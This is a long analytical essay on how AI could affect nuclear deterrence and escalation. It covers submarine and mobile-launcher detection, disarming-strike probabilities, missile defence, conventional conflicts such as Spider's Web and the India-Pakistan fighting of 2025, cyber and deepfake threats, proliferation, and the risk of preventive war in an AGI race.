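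The hider can also use AI. Russian and Chinese missile submarines mostly patrol near home, in waters that their navies can fill with fixed sensors, mines and aircraft. Those sensors continuously record the same stretch of sea, and the navy that owns them knows which of its own vessels were present, so it has much better training data than an intruder. If its sensors detect intruding attack submarines at four times the rate at which the intruders find missile submarines, it will make the first detection in four cases out of five. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, told a US congressional commission that China was partway through arguably the most consequential undersea military expansion since the Cold War.

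Some forecasts are much bolder. According to Asia Times, the engineer David Stupples predicts that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, and Chinese articles claim that an AI-assisted system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, objected that this would need layers of connected active and passive sensors, and presumably a lot of data on the target vessels. Even at 5 per cent survival, an attacker facing ten submarines at sea would have only a 60 per cent chance of sinking them all, assuming each submarine's survival is independent of the others'. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

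Overall, Stefanick judges that missile submarines will probably remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. This forecast has held up better than Stefanick's section on AI because it rests mainly on search geometry and the physics of weak signals.

### Finding a missile on a truck

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers on land. The United States probably already has more satellite images, intercepted signals and aircraft data than its analysts can review. Winter-Levy points out that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training a model. The model would then flag likely launchers in new images and predict where they could have gone since.

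The time since the last sighting matters because a launcher keeps moving while the attacker's missile is in flight. Suppose a truck travels at 50 km an hour and a warhead arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting. The truck could be anywhere within 25 km, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any truck within 5 km, the attacker needs at least 25 warheads for each launcher, or 1,000 for a force of 40. Missiles fired from a nearby submarine might arrive in 10 minutes, in which case the attacker would need only about three per launcher. But doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area it could be in, so the defender can offset much of the attacker's gain by using faster trucks.

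In *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald (2021) simulated radar satellites tracking mobile missile launchers and estimated that an effective system would need 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Several countermeasures that are cheap or already in use would still defeat it. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald argued that other scholars had underestimated how hard tracking is because they implicitly assumed that crews would operate their launchers badly.

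Mobile missile crews can hide under bridges and in tunnels, and move in short bursts when surveillance is poor. Governments can hang netting over roads, build decoy vehicles and, in a war, shoot down satellites to open gaps in coverage. A defender can do all this without matching the attacker's AI, though it does not guarantee the missiles' safety. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, concluded that China could not count on its missiles surviving an attack by the much larger American arsenal, and that the United States could not count on tracking them if China took fairly simple precautions.

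### Forty launchers and no survivors

If an attacker has a chance p of destroying each of n hidden launchers, and the errors are independent, the chance of destroying them all is pⁿ. For 40 launchers and p = 0.95, that is about 13 per cent, and on average two launchers survive. If p is 0.99, the chance of destroying all 40 rises to about 67 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the attacker would need a p of about 0.9987.

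However, errors are unlikely to be independent. A new type of decoy could fool the same software everywhere, and a leak could alert every crew at once. The table compares several invented cases.

| Assumption about the attack | Chance that no launcher survives | Number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, 0.95 each | 13% | 2 on average |
| Independent errors, 0.99 each | 67% | 0.4 on average |
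| 0.99 each, but 0.59 each in the one case in ten when a deception works everywhere | 60% | About 16 if the deception works |
| All or nothing, with a 95% chance of success | 95% | All 40 if the attack fails |

Every row except the one for independent errors at 0.99 has an average accuracy of 95 per cent. When errors are correlated, the attacker is much more likely to succeed against every target, because failures cluster in a few attempts instead of affecting nearly all of them. The 13 per cent figure may therefore understate the danger to the defender.

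Correlation also makes the attacker's estimate less trustworthy. The attacker can use exercises to measure how often its software misses a truck under ordinary conditions, but not how the software would respond to a trick that the defender has saved for a war. If there is a one-in-ten chance that such a trick exists and works, improving the software's ordinary accuracy can never raise the chance of destroying every launcher much above 90 per cent. The attacker must also succeed against every other part of the arsenal. A 67 per cent chance against the launchers and Stefanick's 77 per cent against five submarines combine to about 52 per cent, and that figure leaves out the silos.

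Strategists have long disagreed about how much a few surviving weapons matter. In the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, a strike that destroys 90 per cent of Russia's weapons is pointless because the rest would still devastate the United States. The rival school, damage limitation, holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that the ability to reduce the damage makes a state's threats more credible. Winter-Levy notes that academics mostly favour the first view, while US policy has long followed the second. A government that takes damage limitation seriously might act on an AI system much less capable than the one it would need to destroy every weapon.

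### Cutting off the order and stopping the missiles

An attacker that disabled a rival's nuclear command system might not need to find every weapon. AI could help track mobile command posts, aim anti-satellite weapons and find software flaws. It would be of little help against command bunkers under 700 metres of rock, which do not depend on secrecy to survive.

Cyberattack is the most uncertain part of this route. The attacker would probably need continuous access to the other side's closely guarded networks, and if the intrusion were discovered, it could be mistaken for the start of a nuclear attack. No one can test the malware on the real network, so its designers would have to rely on a model built from incomplete knowledge. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation if the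 commander concludes that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger a response if the leadership appeared to be gone. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is more useful for buying time to hunt for submarines and launchers.

Missile defence has to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them in under 30 minutes. If one submarine with 200 warheads survived and the defence stopped 90 per cent of them, 20 would still arrive. Machine learning could help tell warheads from decoys, but it needs examples to learn from, and rivals can hide their decoys or alter their missile tests to mislead the software. An American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years, according to a figure cited by Winter-Levy. Congress identified close to $24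 billion for the 2026 fiscal year to begin the Golden Dome programme, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*.

Countermeasures are not always cheap, though. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* cites Britain's troubled Chevaline programme as evidence that robust missile decoys can take a long time and a lot of money to develop. This weakens the claim that an attacked state can always respond quickly, at least for hardware that must work in space, which is much harder to get right than netting over a road.

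### A breakthrough faster than the countermeasures

Most arguments that retaliatory forces will survive assume that the side hiding them has time to respond. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If AI systems improved from below human ability to far above it within months, or if a government was slow to react, one side's forces could be exposed to its rival for a time.

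Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence has lasted because a disarming strike was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. By the mid-2030s, AI that automates engineering and administration could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold for the leading country alone. That country could then afford huge fleets of radar and lidar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Its missiles could also become accurate enough to use very small warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and so make leaders less reluctant to order one.

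The tenfold saving is hard to get from Pimpale's own figures. At two space-launch companies, research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration took another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent went on making and operating the products. If AI made all the research, development and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Reaching ten would also require cutting the rest by about 70 to 80 per cent, even though metal, fuel and test facilities would still cost money. Pimpale argues that some of this cut is possible, since a device that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand.

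Missile defence needs an even larger improvement. In Pimpale's illustration, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it targets costs $1 million, and AI then hypothetically cuts the interceptor's cost a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the defence would still have to deal with decoys.

The case is stronger for satellites that track trucks. A tenfold saving would reduce MacDonald's figure of a few hundred billion dollars to a few tens of billions, which a large state could easily afford. But nets and decoys would remain cheap, and the lagging state can buy them without advanced AI. Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily and that underwater drones would have to keep track of them. Stefanick doubts that drones will have the endurance and stealth to do this within the next decade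 or two, but rapid AI-assisted engineering could prove that forecast wrong.

Rivals would see the launch of a large satellite fleet and have time to prepare. A sudden improvement in software that analyses existing data would be harder to notice, and seems the most plausible form of the exception. It would threaten mobile launchers more than submarines, because satellites already collect useful images of land, but no software can find a submarine in data that contain no trace of it. Small arsenals would be the most exposed. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten launchers, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99 per cent for each launcher, that chance would rise to about 90 per cent.

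Even then, a president would have to risk the country on a system that nobody had tested in a real attack. Winter-Levy notes that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not want to start another war or be seen as aggressors. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is a single case and weak evidence of how a leader who expected to lose the advantage within months would act.

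### When fear of exposure is enough

A state may act on the belief that its weapons are vulnerable long before they are. It cannot inspect a rival's software, so it has to guess, and underestimating the threat could be fatal. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect a worried government to build more warheads, move launchers faster and let crews fire without waiting for orders, which reduces the radio traffic an enemy could intercept. It might also remove steps from its launch procedure. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the danger of accidents and escalation would be especially high in states with fewer resources and less experience of managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

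A simple model shows where the pressure to fire first comes from. A leader who compares only expected losses will prefer to fire first when

chance that the rival is about to attack > loss from firing first ÷ loss from being struck first

Suppose that being struck first would do a country 100 units of harm. If its rival is certain to retaliate, firing first might do it 95 units of harm, so its leader would need to be more than 95 per cent sure that an attack was coming to justify firing first. If a first strike could destroy most of the rival's weapons, the harm from firing first might fall to 50, and the leader would need to be only more than 50 per cent sure. The rival can make the same calculation. Launch on warning avoids firing first, but brings back the danger of a false alarm.

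Larger arsenals are a slower consequence. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that doubts about submarines could change how states think about reducing their land- and air-based weapons, because submarines make vulnerable silos tolerable. Pimpale adds that a lagging state might sabotage its rival's AI or even attack its data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists this kind of preventive war among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI.

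These reactions are more likely than a successful disarming strike in the next 20 years, because they require only a plausible rumour of progress and a nervous government. The threatened state can partly reduce the problem itself by choosing safer ways to protect its weapons. Nets, decoys and quieter submarines do so without shortening the time a leader has to decide, whereas delegated launch authority and launch on warning make a mistaken launch easier. The leading state can help by being careful about what it announces. Lalwani and Winter-Levy advise American officials to avoid loose talk of racing to a decisive AI weapon, since a rival that believes such talk may start preparing for a first strike that nobody can carry out.

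## Conventional war, deception and proliferation as the first priority

A state can keep AI out of its nuclear command system, hide its missiles well and still end up in a nuclear war that began with conventional weapons. Nuclear-armed states are involved in fighting often enough to make this a practical concern. In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones, and three weeks later Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Armed forces are also adopting AI faster for conventional fighting than for nuclear command. People who rank this danger first expect AI to do most of its harm in conventional conflicts, by starting them, speeding them up or misleading the leaders who have to end them.

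### Why leaders would keep the launch decision

The strategist Peter W. Singer makes this case in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary published by AI Frontiers. Singer thinks researchers and their funders focus too much on machines launching nuclear weapons, including simulations in which language models choose to escalate, and too little on the ways AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war.

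Some of Singer's reasons are technical or legal. Nobody could trust a machine with the decision unless it could withstand opponents tampering with its inputs, which engineers have found very hard to achieve, and there is no data from a nuclear war to train it on. An American law for the 2025 fiscal year also calls for a human in the loop. But Singer puts more weight on politics. Leaders trust their own judgement and would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court judge, let alone decide on a nuclear strike. A democratic leader who proposed this could expect a public outcry, and an authoritarian one would want to share power even less. On this view, Biden and Xi agreed easily on human control because neither was giving up anything he wanted.

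Most nuclear targets are large and selected in advance, so armed forces also have little need for AI to choose them, except when hunting for mobile launchers. AI is more useful in conventional war, where it speeds up the work of sorting through large numbers of small, moving targets. US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. Singer also cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. That evidence is weaker, because a military would probably not advertise such a project.

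A reader of the AI Frontiers newsletter objected that a leader might consult a brilliant AI adviser as one voice among several, and that the Soviet Perimeter system is a precedent for automating retaliation, though not for automating a first strike. Singer considers it extremely unlikely that a leader would even ask an AI for advice. This is hard to accept after the reported near-boarding of a Chinese ship in spring 2026, which began with an AI-generated intelligence report. A leader can depend on AI without consulting it directly if staff use it to write the briefing.

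### Arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed

Singer names three ways AI could already be making war more likely. The first is an arms race that leaves everyone feeling less safe. In earlier races, a state could be well behind and still deter its rival. Germany launched 17 large warships between 1908 and 1912 to Britain's 29, and still fought the Royal Navy to a draw in 1916. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. But Singer thinks leaders treat second place in AI as total defeat, partly because they fear a rival's lead would be permanent. They also cannot count a rival's AI as they could count its ships. Even with weapons they could count, Americans in the 1950s wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers, and then in missiles.

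Miscalculation could come from deliberate deception, software errors or overconfidence. Chinese war games have practised corrupting an opponent's intelligence, and American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to and spread AI-generated images online. Software trained on one war may misread the next. But Singer thinks overconfident people may be the greater danger. Before 1914, many believed that railways and quick-firing artillery favoured the attacker, which encouraged governments to move first. Trench warfare proved them wrong, and Singer sees a similar belief about AI today. Edward Geist of RAND described the effect in a 2018 article carried by the World Economic Forum, writing that people who expect to lose if they hesitate may get "itchier trigger fingers".

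Uncertainty could also have the opposite effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that governments aware of AI's risks will be more careful about where they use it. Both reactions are plausible, and a government with too little trust in its own AI might still overestimate the threat from a rival's.

Singer uses "machine speed" to mean weapons that leave people less time to decide. The main example is the hypersonic glider, which rides up on a rocket and then steers through the upper atmosphere. Singer says it cuts decision time from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten. The geometry partly supports this. A ground radar can detect a glider at an altitude of 50 km from about 800 km away, which leaves about four and a half minutes if the glider travels at 3 km a second. The same radar can detect a ballistic warhead at an altitude of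 1,000 km from more than 3,000 km away.

However, infrared satellites can detect the rocket that launches either weapon. A country with such satellites would keep its first warning but lose much of the time for radar confirmation, so it would have to base more of its decision on one kind of sensor. That is a serious loss because a second sensor makes an alarm much more reliable. AI seems to contribute little to this loss, since Russia put its Avangard glider into service in 2019 and limits on AI would not remove it. Singer's own remedy is to regulate the gliders themselves.

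### How a conventional strike becomes a nuclear problem

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, examines how conventional fighting could lead to nuclear use. It begins with entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share bases, sensors, networks or missiles, so that an attack on one hits the other. For example, American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead.

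Chernavskikh and Palayer expect AI to worsen this problem if it makes attacks on such systems look more likely to succeed. The attacker may grow bolder, and the defender may feel more pressure to use its nuclear weapons before losing them. Fast targeting also adds a risk of hitting nuclear sites by mistake. The American rate in Iran works out at one target every four minutes. If a war between nuclear powers went at that rate, and one target in 1,000 was a nuclear site that software had labelled as conventional, the attacker would hit ten nuclear sites in four weeks. The error rate is invented, but a staff working that fast would struggle to catch such mistakes.

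Decision-support systems offer a second route. They can describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend a response, and the wording and layout of even a plain description can push a leader towards escalation. Chernavskikh and Palayer are especially doubtful about prediction. Software can calculate where a missile will land because the missile obeys physical laws, but it has much less evidence about an enemy's resolve or intentions, which are what a leader most needs to know in a crisis.

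A state might also threaten or use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat if AI gives its opponent a large conventional advantage. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe this concern about Russia, which may lack the skilled people to compete in new technologies over the long run and could treat nuclear weapons as a low-technology equaliser. Such a decision would be deliberate and based on accurate information, so neither better warning systems nor safer submarines would prevent it.

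The danger of an AI error depends on the states involved. Russia and the United States keep some weapons ready to launch within minutes. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to discover a mistake. Chernavskikh and Palayer also note that China may require a collective decision to use nuclear weapons, which would give others a chance to object. Singer, however, describes the authority as belonging to one man.

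### Drones at Russia's bomber bases

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian nuclear-capable bombers in an operation called Spider's Web. Ukraine's security service had smuggled about 150 small drones into Russia in wooden cabins on trucks, and it launched 117 of them from beside the air bases. Ukraine claims to have hit 41 aircraft. According to Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, independent analysts have confirmed 22.

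Analysts disagree about how much the attack depended on AI. The security service states in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* that the drones combined autonomous algorithms with human control. Some lost their signal and used AI to follow a planned route, and the warheads activated automatically at the target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS writes in *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* that operators outside Russia flew the drones over Russian mobile networks, with open-source autopilot software to keep them steady when the connection lagged. Ukrainian planners had reportedly trained software on Soviet aircraft in museums to recognise weak points such as fuel tanks.

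Bondar found no public confirmation that any drone carried out an AI-assisted strike on its own. Her CSIS colleagues Masao Dahlgren and Lachlan MacKenzie, however, write in *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* that the drones found and struck targets independently. Federico Borsari of CEPA, another Washington think tank, saw no direct evidence of AI guidance in the final approach. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations says that AI here often means simple algorithms trained on very specific data, which are very different from large language models.

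The evidence therefore best supports a modest role for AI, in navigating after a drone lost its signal and perhaps in helping with aiming. In *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, the head of the security service credits a front company in Chelyabinsk, human agents and his best drone pilots. Ukraine probably needed the trucks for this attack but could probably have carried out much the same one without AI.

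The operation also tested the common assumption that conventional attacks on nuclear forces risk nuclear escalation. Russian doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks on infrastructure whose loss would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces. Dahlgren and MacKenzie judge that the strikes met this condition, yet they saw no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture. The American envoy Keith Kellogg warned that "the risk levels are going way up", according to Dhaka Tribune's *Ukraine attack on Russian bombers risks escalation*. But Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council concluded that analysts exaggerate the danger of nuclear escalation from such attacks.

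Part of the explanation may be that Russia lost little of its deterrent. Dahlgren and MacKenzie put Russia's strategic warheads at 2,832, of which 586 are air-launched, and its bombers with a strategic nuclear role at about 65. Early images suggested that the attack destroyed or damaged at least eight of the bombers. If each carried an average share, Russia lost the means to deliver about 70 warheads, or 2.5 per cent of its strategic warheads. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, argues that Russia now uses the bombers mainly for conventional strikes, which has made them conventional targets in practice. Neither point would apply to missile submarines in port, which Starchak thinks could be among the next targets.

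The evidence of Russia's restraint also comes from a small number of cases. Ukraine hit Russian bombers, their bases or early-warning radars at least six times between 2022 and June 2025. Even if each attack had carried a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear response, six attacks would have had about a 74 per cent chance of provoking none. The evidence is therefore consistent with Massa's conclusion, but also with a level of risk that most governments would find alarming.

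Russia has reacted more strongly when it suspected Western help. After Ukraine used Western missiles against targets in Russia in November 2024, Moscow fired a nuclear-capable missile into Ukraine. Its response may therefore depend on whom it blames, and Starchak asks how a state would identify an attacker if nobody claimed responsibility. More autonomy could make identification harder, because a drone that flies itself has no control signal for investigators to trace.

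### Four days between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought in May 2025. Terrorists had killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, and India responded on 7 May by striking nine sites in Pakistan. Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) records India's first use of cruise missiles against Pakistan, Pakistan's first use of conventionally armed ballistic missiles against India, and the first drone attacks by both. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died. Both governments tried to limit the escalation, although they sometimes surprised each other. They made fewer open nuclear threats than in many of their earlier crises.

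Accounts of AI's military role vary. Sareen's *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia* describes Indian systems ranging from autonomous drones to software that predicts supply needs. South Asian Voices (2026) reports AI-targeted strikes on major cities and military installations. Yet none of Clary's main conclusions concerns AI. Cruise missiles, precision artillery and air defences can account for most of the damage he describes. AI may have made some of these weapons more effective, but there is little sign that it determined how the crisis went.

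False information is a better candidate. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) examines conflicts that combine military operations with attacks in cyberspace, space and the media. According to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, Wan concludes that AI-enabled disinformation distorted perceptions of the battlefield and could easily have led to a longer war, with a risk of direct nuclear confrontation. Clary also found an exceptional amount of false information, though much of it needed no AI. Pakistan, for example, alleged that Indian missiles aimed at its territory had landed near the Indian city of Amritsar. Both governments had their own radars and intelligence services, so only evidence from inside those governments could show that fabricated images changed a military decision.

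The location of air strikes in the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan may have been more dangerous than any role AI played. *What can be learned from the latest conflict between India and Pakistan?* (2025), from the British think tank RUSI, suggests that strikes close to Pakistani nuclear command assets helped convince major powers that the fighting was getting out of control. The United States then played a major part in ending it. An Indian missile aimed at an air base could have alarmed Pakistan's nuclear commanders whether or not AI had helped choose the target.

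Judging by the Ukrainian and South Asian cases, conventional fighting seems a likely route to a nuclear crisis, but AI's share of the risk was small in both. AI's share was much larger in the 2026 war with Iran, where all sides used it for targeting. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war provides little evidence of how a nuclear-armed state would react to losing so quickly.

### Attacks on the people who run nuclear forces

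In a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology and identified three risks: new weaknesses in nuclear forces, new routes to nuclear use, and easier proliferation and terrorism. The study reports a range of opinions and gives no probabilities, so it is better evidence of what experts worry about than of how likely those risks are.

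One worry is "digital exhaust", the traces people leave through phones, purchases and social media. On New Year's Day 2023, a Ukrainian missile killed 89 Russian soldiers whose phones, according to the Russian government, had given away their position. An adversary could use AI to search commercial data for people who work with nuclear weapons, identify those who might be open to pressure and send each of them a tailored message. Traditional vetting screens out staff with doubtful loyalty or something to hide, but it is less suited to an enemy who keeps looking for new ways to manipulate the people who passed.

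Shaw and colleagues contrast this with the life of one author's father, a meteorologist whom the US Air Force posted to Montana in 1969. He usually carried less than $10, hunted for meat and ordered from a catalogue at most once a year. Soviet intelligence would have found him very hard to study from a distance, whereas his successors probably have smartphones full of apps.

One interviewee described "digital decimation", an attack prepared over years that would weaken a state's ability to retaliate by 10 per cent or more. This alone would not make a disarming strike attractive. In the earlier example of a 300-warhead force, a 10 per cent loss would reduce the number of warheads expected to arrive from about 24 to 22. Such an attack seems more likely to do harm by causing confusion. If hundreds of missile officers received threats against their families during a crisis, their government might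 take the threats as preparation for a nuclear attack.

An adversary could also target leaders with deepfakes (convincing AI-made audio or video) to provoke a mistaken retaliation, make a real warning look false, or raise doubts about whether a president's own forces would obey. A fake video alone would be unlikely to convince officers that a missile attack was under way, because they would check satellites and radar. A fake video released days before a false alarm could do more damage by making the alarm easier to believe.

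Governments can make such deception harder by authenticating messages and keeping direct lines open to their rivals. Shirley Ann Jackson, one of the interviewees, proposed planting records of fictitious missile officers in commercial databases, so that any attempt to contact them would reveal a deception campaign. These measures need no treaty, which is a reason to start on them early.

### Intrusions into nuclear networks

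An attacker who wants to stop retaliation has to break the right parts of a nuclear command system, but almost any intrusion could cause alarm. Chernavskikh and Palayer give the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons. The attacker may want only to disrupt conventional operations. But a defender who finds hostile software in a network that its nuclear forces use cannot tell whether the attacker means to spy, interfere with a conventional battle or block a launch order, and during a war may assume the last of these.

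AI could help attackers search for software flaws and write code to exploit them, so they could try many more systems. American nuclear command has an estimated 250 separate systems. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance a year of an intrusion that its defenders discover, the chance of at least one such discovery a year would be about 22 per cent. If AI raised the figure for each system to 1 per cent, the overall chance would rise to about 92 per cent. The rates for each system are invented, and the calculation assumes independent intrusions, but it shows how a large network can cause frequent scares even when each part is fairly secure.

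An interviewee told Shaw and colleagues that "you don't have to touch a system to attack it". An intruder might target a supplier, a support organisation or the data used to train a model. Shaw and colleagues also report the view that China and Russia can create weaknesses in a rival's networks as well as exploit existing ones.

Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers find them, and the age of much American equipment may offer some protection. But repairs don't help a country tell whether an attack on satellites that carry both nuclear and conventional messages is aimed at its nuclear deterrent. Separate satellites for the two kinds of message would help more, because an attack on the conventional ones would no longer look like an attack on the deterrent. They would be expensive, and their owner would have to persuade rivals that the two networks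 were separate.

### Help for new nuclear states

AI could also help more states, or terrorists, get nuclear weapons. The hardest step for a new programme is obtaining suitable nuclear material, and several of Shaw and colleagues' interviewees feared that AI and advanced manufacturing could make this easier to do in secret. AI might also give newcomers specialised knowledge, or save them years of work on methods that do not work.

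Some experts rank this danger low because knowledge is only one of the obstacles. A government also needs nuclear material, industrial facilities, trained staff and a lot of money, and has to hide the work from inspectors and foreign intelligence for years. The interviewees stressed that it is difficult to build and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise. A terrorist group would find most of this even harder.

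AI also helps investigators. In a project by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the research group C4ADS in 2019 and 2020, machine learning applied to public trade data identified twice as many potentially high-risk entities as earlier manual work. It also helped produce 50 new leads from more than 4 million records. A secret programme has to avoid suspicious purchases for years because investigators may need to notice only one.

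Suspicion can be dangerous long before a state has a bomb. Singer recalls that both the Bush administration and Saddam Hussein made claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that did not exist, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. The reported AI error of spring 2026 also concerned nuclear proliferation, since the AI wrongly identified components for a weapons programme aboard a Chinese ship. Inventing evidence of a nuclear programme is much easier than building one, so AI may cause a war over suspected proliferation before it helps anyone acquire nuclear weapons.

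## The race to advanced AI as the first priority

People who consider the AI race the most important nuclear risk fear that a government might go to war over a rival's AI, as the United States invaded Iraq over suspected weapons, and that the rival, unlike Iraq, could have nuclear weapons. They are mainly concerned with systems that do not exist yet: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match skilled humans at most mental work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

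Nearly all of this risk is due to AI, and better warning systems would not reduce it, because the war would be deliberate. A race would also make other nuclear dangers worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it would leave states less time to calm crises and negotiate limits, while general-purpose AI would speed up the development of military AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect a race to encourage states to automate nuclear decisions.

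### Why a state might attack

A government would probably need to hold three beliefs before it attacked a rival to stop an AI project:

- The rival's AI will bring lasting dominance, which the literature calls a "decisive strategic advantage". IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* spells out what this could mean for China: either the Communist Party loses power, or the country stops being a great power.
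- The rival would use that dominance, whatever it promises now.
- Attacking now, with all the risks, is better than submitting later.

In this argument, a state that expects AI to neutralise its nuclear deterrent has the most to fear from falling behind. But the two leaders in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so bombing either one's data centres could lead to nuclear war.

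In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain why promises might not help. A country that becomes vastly stronger has less to fear from breaking its promises, because others can no longer punish it. Its leaders may also change, or change their minds once domination is within reach. In Patell and Guest's formal model, a promise reassures the rival only if the leading state would lose at least as much by breaking it as an aggressive government would gain from domination, and few penalties are that large.

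It may not help either that private companies build most advanced AI. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research cited by Patell and Guest.

In practice, a rival might doubt that AI can bring such dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that Washington would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If a government gave each of these three conditions an even chance, assuming the earlier ones held, it would put the risk of domination at one in eight. Whether that risk justifies an attack depends on what else is at stake.

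### A bargain nobody can enforce

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers was that a deal that suits both sides today can fail because one of them will later be strong enough to break it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea to superintelligence using two imaginary countries, Strongland and Weakville. Strongland would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war between them.

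Suppose Weakville and Strongland are competing for goods worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points in a war. If they fight, Weakville can expect to win 20 points and Strongland 80, which leaves them with 10 and 70 after the losses from war. Both would therefore prefer a deal that gives Weakville 20. But Strongland is building an AI that would make it certain to win a war, and it could then take everything. If Weakville is sure this will happen, it does better to fight now for 10 points than to wait and get nothing. Both sides would gain if Strongland could bind itself to the original deal, but it has no way to do so.

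In the table, q is Weakville's estimate of the chance that Strongland will gain dominance and use it. A war now is assumed to end the AI project, and Weakville's independence is worth another 100 points.

| Situation | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Attack pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domination costs Weakville only its share of the goods | 10 | 20 − 20q | 50% |
| Domination also costs its independence | 10 | 20 − 120q | 8% |
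| The same, but Strongland can retaliate with nuclear weapons | −90 | 20 − 120q | 92% |
| Weakville also has nuclear weapons that would survive Strongland's AI | −90 | 20 − 5q | Never |

If Strongland can retaliate, an attack has a 10 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war in which Weakville loses 1,000 points. Weakville keeps its independence and at least 15 points' worth of goods, whatever happens, if it has its own secure second strike.

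A government that put the risk of being dominated at one in eight would attack a non-nuclear rival to save its independence, but not a rival that could retaliate. Strongland's arsenal deters Weakville because the harm from retaliation would outweigh the benefit of attacking. Weakville's own arsenal is a more reliable protection against an attack on Strongland because it removes Weakville's reason to attack. Weakville would then do better to wait even if Strongland could not retaliate.

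The result also depends on how bad leaders think submission would be. If they think losing their independence would be as bad as nuclear war, the threshold against a nuclear-armed Strongland falls from 92 per cent to about 11 per cent. Some people talked this way during the Cold War, using the slogan "better dead than Red".

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for an ordinary nuclear standoff. A first strike pays only if

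value of the prize > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where I is the cost of the strike, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal first. If I is 1 and D is 100, a prize worth about 12 justifies a strike when π is 90 per cent. When π is 10 per cent, the prize has to be worth 910. The paper contends that an AGI race has no such brake, because the winner would dominate in every domain and the loser could not strike back. But this assumes what its author needs to show. Until AGI arrives, both sides still have their ordinary nuclear weapons, and the loser keeps its own afterwards unless AI really can neutralise them.

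### Does racing pay?

Supporters of an AI race often see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration, each state gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

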